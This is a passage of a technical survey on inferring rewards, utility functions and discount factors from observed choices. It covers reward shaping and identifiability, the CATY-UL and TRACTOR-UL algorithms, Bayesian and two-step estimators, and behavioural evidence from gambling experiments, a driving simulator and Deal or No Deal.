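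Kang calls the assumption "a normalization, not a restriction", because it can accommodate any pattern of choice frequencies. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". The first two rows of the table support both descriptions. They differ only in the reward the observer assumes for B, and they fit the observed choices equally well, but they make opposite predictions for the new road. An error in the assumed reward therefore has no visible effect until the environment changes.

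Some predictions don't depend on which of these rewards is the true one. Suppose the transitions stay the same and a bonus adds 0.05 to the person's reward whenever they stay. Two rewards that differ by shaping still differ by the same shaping after the bonus is added, so they still imply the same behaviour. The prediction is the same for all four rows: the share going will fall from 64.8% to 44%. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) on which predictions have this property. The effect of a tax change of known size can be predicted in this way, but only if the observer knows what a euro is worth in units of reward and the tax doesn't affect what happens afterwards. A car tax that changed future resale prices would fail the second condition.

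A second assumption is that rewards depend only on the state. A shaping term must then be the same for every action in a state, so all the actions must lead to the same average h. In state A, one action leads to A and the other to B, so h(A) must equal h(B), and the observer knows the rewards up to a constant. When transitions are random, the observer may not be able to determine the rewards this precisely, because two actions with different outcomes can still have the same average h.

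Kang examines this assumption in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that tries to learn the reward and the shaping term separately. He finds that the method recovers the true reward, up to a constant, if four conditions hold:

- The reward depends only on the state.
- The transitions involve no chance.
- The possible transitions link all the states closely enough.
- The training reaches its exact optimum.

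If any one of them fails, the guarantee is lost.

The assumption can also be false even when it fits the data perfectly. In the third row of the table, for example, the person's enjoyment of the journey appears as a small liking for the destination. With more than two actions per state, though, the observed frequencies can contradict the assumption.

Shehab and colleagues consider rewards that may change from stage to stage, which leaves a separate function h free at every stage. They choose the reward that changes least often among all those that fit, and give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds it exactly. Alternatively, they look for rewards built from as few features as possible. Both criteria favor simple explanations, which may suit someone whose goals rarely change, but we cannot tell from the choice data whether the person's goals rarely change.

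### Explaining behaviour and reproducing it

Econometricians need these assumptions to predict how people will behave under new conditions and to judge whether they will be better off. Many machine-learning researchers only want a system that acts as the demonstrator did, and any row of the table is enough for that as long as the environment stays the same.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that fitting the choice frequencies directly, without any reward, is equivalent to a standard version of inverse reinforcement learning restricted to rewards of the form σ log π. They also show that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the gap between the imitator's behaviour and the best available fit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated episodes.

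Their bound on the error in the inferred reward shrinks at the same rate, but they weight each error by how strongly it affects the fit. A feature weight that has no effect on behaviour could be completely wrong without adding to the measured error. This measure is sensible for imitation, but it gives little assurance to an economist who then studies a different environment, where those features may affect behaviour.

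### Observing the person elsewhere

The ambiguity in the example disappears if the observer also sees what the person does after the road changes. Both actions now lead back to A, so the choice frequencies directly give the difference between the two immediate rewards. Among the shaped versions of the original reward, only those with h(A) = h(B) give a difference of 1. These differ from the original only by a constant added to every reward, which affects no choice.

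In practice the estimate would be poor, because the person would go about 22,000 times for each time they stayed. A record of realistic length would show only that going is much better than staying, but that would still be enough to reject the other three rows of the table.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a way to see when two environments are not enough. If shaping the true reward with one function in the first environment and a different function in the second produces the same new reward, then that new reward explains behaviour in both environments as well as the true reward does.

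Changing where one action leads from one state is enough to identify the reward up to a constant when there are two states, but far from enough when there are a hundred. If the two environments differ only in that transition, any h with the same average over the old and new destinations gives a shaped reward that fits the person's choices in both. With a hundred states, this is a single condition on the hundred values of h. It leaves 99 degrees of freedom, only one of which is the harmless addition of a constant.

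In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rolland and colleagues study several experts who share a reward but face different transitions and discount factors. According to Rawat and Rust, the paper proves that when the transition matrices are linearly independent, the inferred reward gives the right behaviour in new environments even if the observer has not fully determined it.

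A different discount factor can also replace a second environment. An experimenter can announce that the task may end after any stage with a known probability, which reduces the weight of later rewards just as less patience would. A deadline provides similar information if the rewards don't change over time. At the last stage only immediate rewards matter, so the choice frequencies give the difference in reward between going and staying. One stage earlier, the frequencies also reflect what the person expects in A and B, and the observer can use them to work out the reward in B.

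Adding demonstrators in the same environment does not help the observer distinguish a reward from its shaped versions. Kim and colleagues suppose that the observer has several imperfect demonstrators and knows an upper bound on how far each falls short of the best policy. They keep only the rewards compatible with every bound. A new demonstrator can never enlarge this set, and always shrinks it if the demonstrator spends enough time on untried actions and has a low enough bound. But shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, the average of −h over the starting states, so each demonstrator's shortfall stays the same. The extra demonstrators help the observer learn which policies are good in this environment, but every shaped version of a compatible reward remains compatible unless it breaks the limits on reward size that Kim and colleagues impose separately.

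An observer who designs the tasks can learn much faster. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) assumes that the person has a fixed, unknown reward for each state and that each task adds a known bonus. In each task, the person can stay in their current state forever or move to a reference state with zero reward. Staying implies that the unknown reward plus the bonus is at least zero, while leaving implies that the sum is at most zero. By adjusting the bonuses, the observer can use each task to halve the range of possible rewards for every state at once.

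This method doesn't need softmax noise, and the known bonuses fix the unit of the rewards. But it assumes that the person never chooses the worse option and that the observer sees their complete behaviour in each task. A single mistake by the person early in the search would make the observer search the wrong half of the range.

Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that the observer does not choose. A machine proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The machine uses a central estimate of the rewards still possible, and each demonstration rules out at least half the possibilities around that estimate. With d + 1 states, the machine makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes. In a slightly more general problem, no method can guarantee fewer than on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes.

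If the same task repeats, the machine can avoid mistakes by copying the first demonstration, without learning the reward. It learns more about the reward when a person corrects it on an unfamiliar task.

### How much the future counts

The discount factor β is also often unknown. The formula for r above works with any β, so every discount factor can explain the softmax choice frequencies from one environment when paired with its own reward. Rawat and Rust report that Abbring and Daljord (2020) showed how certain restrictions on rewards can determine β if the person's beliefs about the transitions are correct.

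A simple restriction of this kind is that an action costs the same in two situations but pays off at different times. Suppose a farmer can plant a crop or sell the land, which pays 0 and ends the problem. Planting costs c. One crop yields a reward of 10 at the next stage and the other yields 10 a stage later, with no further choices. With a noise scale of 4, a farmer who plants the first crop 88.1% of the time and the second 85.5% of the time values planting at 8 and 7.1 respectively. So

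10β − c = 8

10β² − c = 7.1.

The first equation holds for β = 0.9 and a planting cost of c = 1, but also for β = 0.8 and c = 0. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes c and leaves 10β − 10β² = 0.9, which has two solutions, β = 0.9 and β = 0.1. If β were 0.1, planting would have to give an immediate reward of 7, so an observer who knows that planting has a cost can reject that solution.

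The calculation depends on a difference of 2.6 percentage points between the two planting rates. The observer would need nearly 1,400 choices about each crop for that difference to be twice its standard error. Rawat and Rust also mention a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues, who identify both rewards and discount factors by observing experts with different planning horizons.

Cao, Wu and Xu (2024) allow the discount rate to vary over time and give sufficient conditions for recovering it together with an investor's utilities. Robert Merton's investment model shows why investment data can separate the discount rate from utility. Suppose an investor has an infinite horizon and a power utility function for consumption, with relative risk aversion η. If stocks return 4 percentage points more than a safe asset on average, with a volatility of 20%, the investor puts a share 1/η of their wealth into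 stocks, whatever their discount rate. Someone who holds half their wealth in stocks therefore has η = 2.

Their spending then reveals their patience. If the safe asset pays 1% and η = 2, the model predicts that they spend a fraction (ρ + 0.02)/2 of their wealth each year, where ρ is the annual discount rate. Spending of 3% implies that ρ is 4%. Two observations are enough because the power function leaves only one unknown number for risk and one for patience. Inferring a utility function of unknown shape would require much more varied data.

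### Rewards and a curved utility together

Merton's investor has a separate utility for consumption at each moment. Different difficulties arise when both the rewards and the utility over the return are unknown, which Lazzati and Metelli regard as the hardest case. If that utility is curved, even potential shaping can change behaviour.

Suppose that the earlier gamble, which pays 150 euros or nothing at even odds, pays a winner at the next stage, with no discounting, and that h is 150 in the "won" state and 0 elsewhere. The shaped reward pays 75 euros for choosing the gamble, which is the average of h over the two outcomes. It pays nothing later, because subtracting h cancels the 150 euros in the "won" state. A risk-neutral person values the gamble the same as before. For a person with square-root utility and no other money, the gamble has become a sure 75 euros, and they now prefer it to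 the sure 50 they would have chosen over the original gamble.

So once the utility is curved, behaviour can distinguish some rewards that a risk-neutral person's behaviour could not. Other ambiguities remain, even if the observer knows the utility. If the shaping term uses the value of h in the state actually reached, instead of the average, and h is the same at the start and at every possible end, the additions cancel along every path. Each path then has the same return as before, so whatever the person's utility over returns, the observer cannot tell from their behaviour at which stage they received the reward.

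When the utility is also unknown, the observer may be unable to separate it from the rewards. If the person receives only one outcome x, at the end, their choices depend only on U(r(x)). The observer can then assign almost any rewards that keep the outcomes in the right order and adjust U to compensate. Separating the two requires rewards that add up over several stages.

Suppose a person's choices between gambles show that they assign a utility of 1 to one concert and 1.41 to two concerts attended at different times. If each concert carries a reward of 1, then U(1) = 1 and U(2) = 1.41, which fits a square root. But if the second concert carries a reward of only 0.41 because the person has just been to one, U could be a straight line. The observer can attribute the curvature to risk attitude only by assuming that the second concert is as rewarding as the first. Even then, the unit of reward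 is arbitrary, because doubling all the rewards and stretching U to match leaves every choice the same.

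## Algorithms and the simulations that test them

An observer needs the person's full policy and the true transition probabilities to check exactly whether a utility function belongs to the feasible set. In practice the observer has only a record of episodes. Lazzati and Metelli designed two algorithms for this situation. The observer has watched the person in N problems with the same horizon and knows the rewards. The observer must estimate the transition probabilities, but can draw a next state for any state, action and stage as often as they like, as with a simulator.

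CATY-UL (from "compatibility") tests a utility function that somebody proposes, and TRACTOR-UL (from "extractor") searches for one that fits.

### Rounding the returns

Both algorithms include the accumulated reward in the state when they plan. To limit how many values this reward can take, Lazzati and Metelli replace the range from 0 to H with a grid of points spaced ε₀ apart. A utility function then becomes a list of about H/ε₀ numbers, one for each grid point.

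The algorithms round the person's returns and the planner's rewards differently. They split a recorded return that falls between two grid points across both points. On a ten-euro grid, a return of 47 euros counts as 0.3 of a return of 40 and 0.7 of a return of 50, which keeps the average at 47. For planning, they round the reward at each stage to the nearest grid point, so the accumulated reward stays on the grid. With S states, the enlarged problem then has at most about S × H/ε₀ situations per stage.

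Rounding moves each reward by at most ε₀/2 and the return by at most Hε₀/2. The effect on utility depends on how steep the utility function U is, so the theory assumes that U rises by at most L per unit of return. The expected utility of a policy then changes by at most LHε₀/2. The square-root utility is infinitely steep at zero, so no value of L covers it, but replacing a short stretch of the curve near zero with a straight line is enough to fix this. With L = 10, the value used in the tests below, the line would cover the first 50 euros of the survey problem. All the rewards in that problem are multiples of ten euros, so a grid of 501 points represents it without rounding error.

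### Testing one candidate

CATY-UL takes a candidate utility function and a threshold Δ, and works as follows.

1. Estimate the distribution of the person's returns from the recorded episodes, and use it to compute their expected utility under the candidate.
2. Estimate the transition probabilities, and work backwards through the enlarged problem to find the highest expected utility anyone could achieve under the candidate.
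3. Subtract the first figure from the second. This is the estimated non-compatibility.
4. Do the same for every problem, add up the results, and accept the candidate if the total is at most Δ.

The person who chose the bold action gets a return of 1, 1.5 or 2 with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Suppose that in 100 episodes these returns come up 43, 48 and 9 times. The utility G⁴/8 makes the bold action optimal, with an expected utility of 0.566, but the average utility of the recorded returns is only 0.538. The estimated non-compatibility of G⁴/8 is therefore about 0.03, although the true value is zero, and with Δ = 0 the algorithm would wrongly reject it. For the linear utility, which does not fit, the estimate is 0.07 and the true value is 0.05. A threshold of 0.05 would therefore correctly accept G⁴/8 and reject the linear utility.

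Theorem 5.1 gives an amount of data that is sufficient for a margin of error ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm then accepts every candidate whose true total is at most Δ − ε and rejects every candidate whose total is above Δ + ε. Candidates in between may be accepted or rejected. The table lists the sufficient amount for each problem, leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors. A is the number of actions.

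| | One candidate | Many candidates, same data |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes of the person | (N²H²/ε²) log(N/δ) | (N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴) log(HNL/δε) |
| Sampled transitions | (N²SAH⁴/ε²) log(SAHNL/δε) | (N²SAH⁵/ε²)(S + log(SAHN/δ)) |

The factor N² arises because errors add up across problems, so the estimate for each problem has to be accurate to about ε/N. Testing many candidate utility functions takes more episodes than testing one because some of them will magnify chance variation in the data. Halving ε requires four times as many episodes for one candidate and 16 times as many for a collection.

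For a single five-stage problem with L = 10 and ε = 0.5, which is a tenth of the utility scale, the leading terms come to 100 episodes for one candidate and a million for many candidates. The grid used in the proof would have about 720,000 points. These are worst-case guarantees, so much less data may be enough. Nobody can watch one person for a million episodes, but Lazzati and Metelli could run CATY-UL on their survey because they had asked respondents for whole policies, which they could simulate as often as they wanted.

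### Searching for a candidate

TRACTOR-UL starts from any utility function and improves it step by step.

1. Find the best policy for the current guess in each problem, and simulate K episodes to estimate how often it reaches each return.
2. Subtract how often the person reaches each return. The difference is positive for returns that the best policy reaches more often than the person does.
3. Lower the utility of each return by a step size α times this difference. Where the difference is negative, the utility goes up.
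4. Replace the result with the nearest list of values that never decreases, rises by at most L per unit of return, and still satisfies U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H.
5. Repeat T times and return the average of all the guesses.

The reasoning is that if the person passes up returns they could have had, those returns are probably worth less to them than the current guess implies. The third step moves downhill on the total non-compatibility. For any one policy, the expected utility is linear in the values of U, so the best achievable expected utility is the maximum of many linear functions. That makes the non-compatibility convex, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

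Suppose the search for the bold person's utility starts from the straight line U(G) = G, with α = 0.1 and exact probabilities. The best policy is then the steady action. Its probability of giving 1.5 is 0.3 higher than the bold action's, and its probabilities of giving 1 and 2 are 0.2 and 0.1 lower. The first update raises U(1) from 1 to 1.02 and lowers U(1.5) from 1.5 to 1.47. It would also raise U(2) to 2.01, but the fourth step sets it back to 2. After four updates, U(1) is 1.08 and U(1.5) is 1.38. The bold action is now best, so the differences are zero and the search stops. If the search starts from G²/2 instead, it stops after three updates with U(1) = 0.56 and U(1.5) = 1.04.

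Theorem 5.2 assumes that the person's own utility satisfies the limit L, that the fourth step is exact, and that the observer has as much data as CATY-UL needs for many candidates. With suitable settings and a number of updates on the order of

T = N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴,

the result has a total non-compatibility of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. So the guarantee is for a utility function close to the feasible set, and the person's own utility may be far from it, as the two end points above show.

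In some problems even this guarantee means little. In the survey problem, nobody can earn more than 3,000 euros, but the utility scale runs to 5,000. TRACTOR-UL allows flat stretches, so it permits a function that stays at zero up to 3,000 euros and then rises in a straight line to the maximum. This function gives every policy an expected utility of zero, so its non-compatibility is zero whatever the participant answered. A function that rises very slightly over the first 3,000 euros has a non-compatibility close to zero. Dividing by the best policy's expected utility, as Lazzati and Metelli did when they compared four curves on the survey, would reveal such a function, but TRACTOR-UL minimises the undivided difference.

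### What the tests measured

Lazzati and Metelli first ran TRACTOR-UL on the answers of participant 10, whom they picked arbitrarily. They tried three starting utilities (linear, square-root and square) with six step sizes between 0.01 and 10,000, and ran each combination five times for 70 updates per run.

A step size of 100 worked best. Steps below 5 hardly changed the utility function, and 10,000 did worse than 100. The paper explains that the algorithm's fourth step cancels most of a small change, and that many of the functions that fit lie at the edge of what the algorithm allows. One resulting curve, for participant 10, is flat from 1,000 to 3,000 euros, as if money beyond the first 1,000 added no utility. This participant's policy mostly leads to returns of around 500 euros, whereas the best policy under the square-root utility has some chance of 1,000 or more but also a large chance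 of 300 or less. The algorithm can account for this caution only by lowering the utility of high returns. The starting point affected the position of the final curve but had little effect on its shape.

They then generated random problems, the largest with 1,000 states and 20 actions, and also ran the algorithm on groups of 5 and 20 problems. They produced the behaviour by computing the best policy for an S-shaped utility, which is convex for small returns and concave for large ones, and adding some noise. With more problems, the algorithm needed more updates to reach a given fit. Adding states or actions made each update take longer to compute but did not increase the number of updates needed. Both findings agree with Theorem 5.2, in which T depends on N but not on S or A.

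The best step size here was 1. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that fewer utilities fit several problems at once, so the search needs finer steps. That may be only part of the explanation, since three of the five tests seem to have used a single problem each.

These results are encouraging for the search itself, because the tests used only 70 updates, while the leading term of the theorem gives about a million for one five-stage problem at ε = 0.5. But the researchers reported how well the inferred utility explained the behaviour, not how close it was to the S-shaped curve used to generate that behaviour. They knew that curve, so they could have measured the distance. Simulations can't show whether real people fit the model. The run on participant 10 can't either, because the algorithm would still look for the best-fitting curve if the answers had come from prospect theory or coin flips. Neither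 experiment tested whether a curve inferred from some of a participant's answers predicts the others.

### Distributions over candidates

A Bayesian method assigns a probability to every candidate reward or utility function instead of returning a single curve. It combines a prior with a likelihood, which is the probability that a person with a given function would have made the recorded choices. Ramachandran and Amir introduced this approach to inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis generalised it in 2011 by also treating the person's policy as unknown. They assume softmax choice and put priors on both the reward function and how precisely the person chooses.

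Their basic algorithm draws a reward function and a precision from the priors, solves the decision problem for that reward function, and computes the probability of the recorded actions under the resulting softmax policy. If this probability is higher than under the current pair, the algorithm moves to the new pair. Otherwise it moves with probability equal to the ratio of the new probability to the current one. Each round requires solving the decision problem again. After many rounds, the share of rounds spent at each pair approximates the posterior distribution. The printed pseudocode also divides by the prior density, which would cancel the effect of the prior, but the general formula before it gives the plain ratio.

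The same procedure can also infer a utility function when the rewards are known. Suppose three utility functions are equally likely before any choices are observed, and the person chooses between the bold and the steady action many times, with a noise scale of 0.05.

| Utility | Bold minus steady | Chance of choosing bold | Posterior after 10 bold out of 10 | Posterior after 7 bold out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
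| Linear | −0.050 | 27% | under 0.01% | 1% |
| G⁴/8 | 0.035 | 67% | 14% | 56% |
| U(1) = 1, U(1.5) = 1.1 | 0.070 | 80% | 86% | 43% |

The last two functions both make the bold action optimal, so they fit equally well in the feasible set. The softmax model can separate them because people should choose the worse action more often when it loses them less utility. Ten bold choices in a row therefore favour the function with the larger gap in value between the actions, and a few steady choices favour the other.

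This works only if the noise scale is known. A person with utility G⁴/8 and half the noise would behave almost exactly like a person with the third utility. If the noise scale is also uncertain, much of the result depends on its prior.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis criticise the likelihood in the 2007 method because, by their account, it scores a reward function by the exponential of the summed values of the chosen actions, without dividing by the total over all available actions. Adding the same positive constant to every reward then raises the score, although it changes no choice. They also found that the result depended most on the sampler's starting reward function, and that sampling improved on it slightly but consistently.

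Their own method can yield a policy that serves the person better than the person's behaviour. If some of the choices were slips, an imitator would copy them, while a planner that maximises the inferred reward would not. They report large improvements, measured by the person's true preferences. The benefit depends on the apparent slips being mistakes, since a deliberate choice that the model can't represent would also count as noise.

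### Starting from choice frequencies

Econometricians face the same computational burden when they estimate rewards by maximum likelihood, because the standard method solves the whole decision problem for every trial value of the reward parameters. In 1993 Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid these repeated solutions. The value of an early choice depends on what the person will do later, and their method estimates that later behavior directly from the data.

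Rawat and Rust describe the resulting two-step method. The first step estimates the transition probabilities and how often people choose each action in each state. The second uses these frequencies to compute what follows from each action, then finds the reward parameters that make the softmax formula best match the choices.

We can try this on the person who goes from A to B 64.8% of the time, again with a discount factor of 0.9 and a noise scale of 0.1. Staying and being in B pay 0, and going pays an unknown θ. Someone who stays now will probably go later, and with these frequencies and discounting, the later trip is worth 0.854θ at present. Staying also has a value of 0.085, because the person can wait for a moment when the unobserved shocks favour one of the actions. We already know from the frequencies that going is worth 0.061 more than staying, so

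θ − (0.854θ + 0.085) = 0.061,

which gives the correct value, θ = 1. At no point did we have to find the best policy.

If the reward is a weighted sum of K known features, the second step requires solving K + 1 systems of linear equations only once. The estimated rewards are somewhat less precise, because they inherit errors from the estimated frequencies. In 2002 Aguirregabiria and Mira proposed repeating the procedure, using the fitted model's predicted frequencies instead of the observed ones. If the repetitions converge, they give the same estimate as maximum likelihood applied to the choices.

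Recent work has mainly focused on scaling to larger problems. Rawat and Rust mention a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that avoids repeatedly solving the decision problem in a different way and is reportedly up to a thousand times faster. A 2025 method by Nguyen uses neural networks to approximate the values when there are too many states to list.

An observer could apply the two steps to a utility over returns by treating each possible return as a feature and its utility as that feature's weight. The observer would then need choice frequencies for every combination of state, stage and accumulated reward, and most of those combinations would be rare or missing in a record of ordinary behaviour.

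### Choosing among candidates that fit equally well

Two-step estimators give a single answer because the analyst fixes some rewards in advance or assumes a formula with few parameters. The other methods need a different rule for selecting one answer. The table shows the results of several such rules for the person who chose the bold action. The last column gives each rule's prediction for a new choice between a sure return of 1 and an even chance of 2 or nothing.

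| Rule | U(1) | U(1.5) | Bold minus steady | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACTOR-UL from a straight line | 1.08 | 1.38 | almost 0 | sure 1 |
| TRACTOR-UL from G²/2 | 0.56 | 1.04 | almost 0 | even chance |
| Average of the feasible set | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.07 | even chance |
| Largest gap between the actions | near 0 | near 0 | near 0.2 | even chance |

With small steps, TRACTOR-UL stops as soon as the person's choice becomes optimal, so the inferred utility curve is close to the starting curve and the person appears almost indifferent. The starting curve therefore acts as an unstated prior.

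Lazzati and Metelli have also studied the average as a rule for choosing among reward functions. According to Kim and colleagues, who use a related idea in their own method, this work gives a closed formula for the centroid of the feasible set. The centroid doesn't depend on a starting point. It equals the Bayesian average when the prior is uniform and the person makes no mistakes, so it depends on which quantity the prior is uniform over. A uniform prior over the values of U gives a different average from a uniform prior over, say, degrees of risk aversion.

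The largest-gap rule comes from Ng and Russell's linear program for rewards, which maximizes the gap in value between the best and second-best actions. Applied to this person, it gives an extreme utility under which only a return of 2 has any value. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis add that the rule needs a good estimate of the person's policy, including in states they seldom visit, and that in some problems the best two actions are always equally good.

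Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, whose earlier work TRACTOR-UL builds on, add a bonus for varied behaviour and choose the reward under which the demonstrations are least suboptimal. The bonus gives each reward exactly one best policy, so a reward fits perfectly only if its policy reproduces the choice frequencies in the demonstrations. Their problem stays convex when transitions involve chance, which is not generally true of maximum likelihood. They prove an error rate of 1/n, much better than the bound for TRACTOR-UL, but the two errors are different quantities and the better rate relies on the bonus.

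Likelihood-based methods tend to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, even when it is a common mistake. Kim and colleagues construct datasets in which a standard likelihood estimator keeps a fixed error, while their own feasible set gets arbitrarily close to the set of rewards that make the best policy optimal. Their upper limit on each demonstrator's shortfall serves the same purpose as Δ in CATY-UL. The method excludes the true reward if the limit is too low and rules out very little if it is too high. Setting such a limit for the survey participants would require knowing how well people plan over five stages, which can't be inferred from their answers without assuming a utility function.

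## Observed behaviour in laboratory tasks and in the field

### After a win or a loss

In 1990 Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson published experiments, some with real money, on how people gamble after winning or losing. The participants knew the odds. Those who had just won took more risk than usual, which Thaler and Johnson named the house-money effect, after gamblers who treat their winnings as the casino's money. Those who had just lost were generally more cautious, except when a gamble offered a chance to get back to where they had started. Thaler and Johnson called this the break-even effect.

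The house-money effect resembles the switch in the wallet problem. A square-root utility over the money won in the experiment could produce the effect, but a smooth utility over total wealth could hardly do so, because a win of 30 dollars barely changes a person's wealth.

The break-even effect requires a more unusual utility curve. Someone who has lost 30 euros might be offered a choice between winning back 10 for certain and a one-in-three chance of winning back all 30. Both options average 10 euros, so a person whose utility is concave between −30 and 0 takes the sure 10, and preferring the gamble requires a curve that is convex over part of that range. If the same person also refuses an even chance of winning or losing another 9 euros, the curve must rise less from −30 to −21 than it does from −39 to −30. A single increasing utility function over returns can meet both requirements, but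 only if it rises steeply just below zero, where prospect theory would put the reference point.

### Pumping up a balloon

In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, a participant inflates a balloon on a screen and earns a few cents with each pump. They can stop and bank the money at any time, but if the balloon bursts, they lose what they earned on it. Psychologists use the task because people who pump more tend to report more risky habits, such as drug use.

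In the standard version, the balloon is equally likely to burst at any pump from the first to the 128th, so it survives k pumps with probability (128 − k)/128. For someone with the power utility x^γ, the best number of pumps maximises k^γ(128 − k), which gives

k = 128γ/(1 + γ).

A risk-neutral person should stop at 64 pumps and a person with square-root utility at about 43. But these figures apply only to someone who knows the odds, which experimenters don't tell participants.

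In 2005 Thomas Wallsten, Timothy Pleskac and Carl Lejuez compared several models of how people play the Balloon Analogue Risk Task. In the best-fitting model, people choose a number of pumps before each balloon, assume that every pump is equally likely to burst it, and revise their estimate of that chance after each balloon. The chance actually rises from 1 in 128 on the first pump to certainty on the last.

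This changes what an observer should infer about utility. Someone who always stops at 43 pumps sees about a third of their balloons burst. If they assume a constant chance p of bursting, they will estimate it at just under 1% per pump. Their best number of pumps is then −γ/log(1 − p), so stopping at 43 implies a γ of about 0.40, which is more risk-averse than square-root utility (γ = 0.5). A risk-neutral person who thought the chance was 2.3% per pump would also stop at 43.

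The model calculates the value of each balloon separately and leaves out money the participant has already banked, so a good fit is not evidence for or against a house-money effect.

### Following an erratic driver

Singh and colleagues, in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, asked ten people to follow another car in a realistic driving simulator. Using a steering wheel and pedals, participants had to stay as close behind the leading car as they could without hitting it, with no more at stake than in a game. Every 1.5 seconds the leader carried on as before, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. The researchers explained the four manoeuvres and their timing but not the probabilities. Each participant had about a minute to get used to the car. The researchers then fitted their model to a second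 minute of driving and tested it on a third.

They inferred a cost function with six weighted terms, including ones for falling behind and changing speed abruptly. They also inferred each driver's coherent risk measure, expressed as the set of probabilities the driver guards against. They compared this model with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which the driver minimises the average cost under the true probabilities. Both models used softmax choice.

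In the third minute, the risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars better for all ten drivers. Its error was 2.6% to 22% smaller than the other model's, and about 11% smaller on average. The improvement was largest for a driver who stayed about six car lengths behind. According to the risk-sensitive model, this driver treated the chance of braking as somewhere between 0.5 and 0.85. The driver's inferred cost weights were almost the same in both models, so the improvement seems to come from the risk measure. For another driver, who stayed about three car lengths behind, the inferred probabilities showed no clear bias, and the two models predicted the distance about equally well.

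The ordinary model clearly did better in four of the cautious driver's 51 test segments. The cars were five or six lengths apart in all four, so a collision was unlikely. Singh and colleagues attribute these errors to slight overfitting and expect more training data to reduce them.

The study can't show how much of the improvement comes from attitudes to risk. If the inferred set contains a single probability distribution, the "risk-averse" driver is a risk-neutral one who has the probabilities wrong. The ordinary model used the true probabilities, which the participants had to guess after seeing about 40 manoeuvres. A third model, risk-neutral but with freely fitted probabilities, would have shown how much the risk measure adds. The leader made the same sequence of moves for everyone, so the differences between drivers are not due to what they saw.

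In the group's first version of the game, from 2017, ten people steered a simpler simulated car with a joystick while a timer counted down to the leader's next move. The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance better than the ordinary model for eight of them. For one of the other two, its error was about twice as large as the ordinary model's. The set inferred for this person contained almost every possible probability, so the model predicted that they would prepare for the worst at every moment.

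Neither version tested for the house-money effect, which a coherent risk measure rules out if the driver judges each decision afresh.

### Deal or No Deal

Television game shows offer much larger stakes than laboratory tasks. Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) analysed the choices of 151 contestants on *Deal or No Deal*, 51 from the Netherlands, 47 from Germany and 53 from the United States. The Dutch show had 26 closed briefcases, with prizes from one cent to 5 million euros and an average of about 400,000 euros. The average prize was about 25,000 euros in the German show and about 100,000 euros in the American one.

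The contestant picks one briefcase to keep and then opens others in up to nine rounds, revealing which prizes are no longer available. After each round, a "banker" offers to buy the contestant's briefcase. If the contestant says "Deal", they receive that sum and the game ends. A contestant who always says "No Deal" gets whatever is in the briefcase.

The chances are almost completely known. The prizes are distributed at random, a scoreboard shows which ones are left, and the banker does not know what the contestant's briefcase contains. Contestants have to predict only the next offer, which follows a regular pattern. If the current offer is a share b of the average remaining prize in round r, Post and colleagues predict that the next share will be

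b + (1 − b)ρ^(9 − r),

where ρ is about 0.8. For example, a Dutch contestant who is offered half of the average in round 5 can expect about 74% in round 6. The formula explains roughly 95% of the variation in the amounts offered.

Contestants receive no money until the game ends, so in Lazzati and Metelli's model their accumulated reward is zero at every decision. Earlier luck can therefore affect a choice only through the remaining prizes and the offers. Two contestants with the same utility function who face the same prizes and offer in the same round should choose alike, whatever happened in earlier rounds. This also holds for a utility over total wealth if the two contestants are equally wealthy.

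Post and colleagues grouped the decisions by the contestant's earlier luck. They classed a contestant as a loser if removing the smallest prize, the best possible next pick, would still leave the average remaining prize in the lowest third for that round. They classed a contestant as a winner if the average would still be in the highest third after the worst possible pick. The table shows how often each group accepted the offer in the Dutch show and in a later classroom version.

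| | Losers | Neutral | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch television show | 14% | 31% | 25% |
| Classroom, average prize about 40 euros | 3% | 21% | 19% |

Losers took more risk even though the banker offered them a larger share of the average prize. One of them, a Dutch contestant called Frank, opened the briefcase with 500,000 euros in round 7, and his average remaining prize fell from 102,006 to 2,508 euros. Two rounds later he refused a sure 6,000 euros for an even chance of 10,000 or 10, and won 10. A power utility x^k leads to this choice only if k is above about 1.36, so his utility would have to be distinctly convex.

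After good luck earlier in the game, a German contestant named Susanne refused 125,000 euros in favour of an even chance of 100,000 or 150,000. The offer equalled the average of the two prizes, so a risk-neutral person would have been indifferent. Her choice therefore rules out only a strictly concave utility over that range, although Post and colleagues call it a clear display of risk-seeking.

### Luck or stakes

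In a single show, bad luck also lowers the stakes. A fixed utility function that is nearly straight for small sums and bends sharply for large ones could therefore explain why losers are bold. But it would also make winners very cautious, because they are playing for the largest sums.

Post and colleagues tested this with a flexible utility function that includes the power and exponential functions as special cases and has a parameter for the wealth that contestants add to their winnings. They assumed that contestants look only one round ahead, which fits what many of them say on the show, and checked that planning the whole game gave similar estimates. Under the function they inferred for the Dutch contestants, an even chance of 1,000 euros or nothing is worth 497 euros, which is close to risk-neutral, but an even chance of a million or nothing is worth only about 70,000. Even with this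 strong risk aversion at high stakes, the function predicts that both losers and winners would accept offers sooner than they did. For the German contestants, the function fitted no better than assuming that everyone was risk-neutral.

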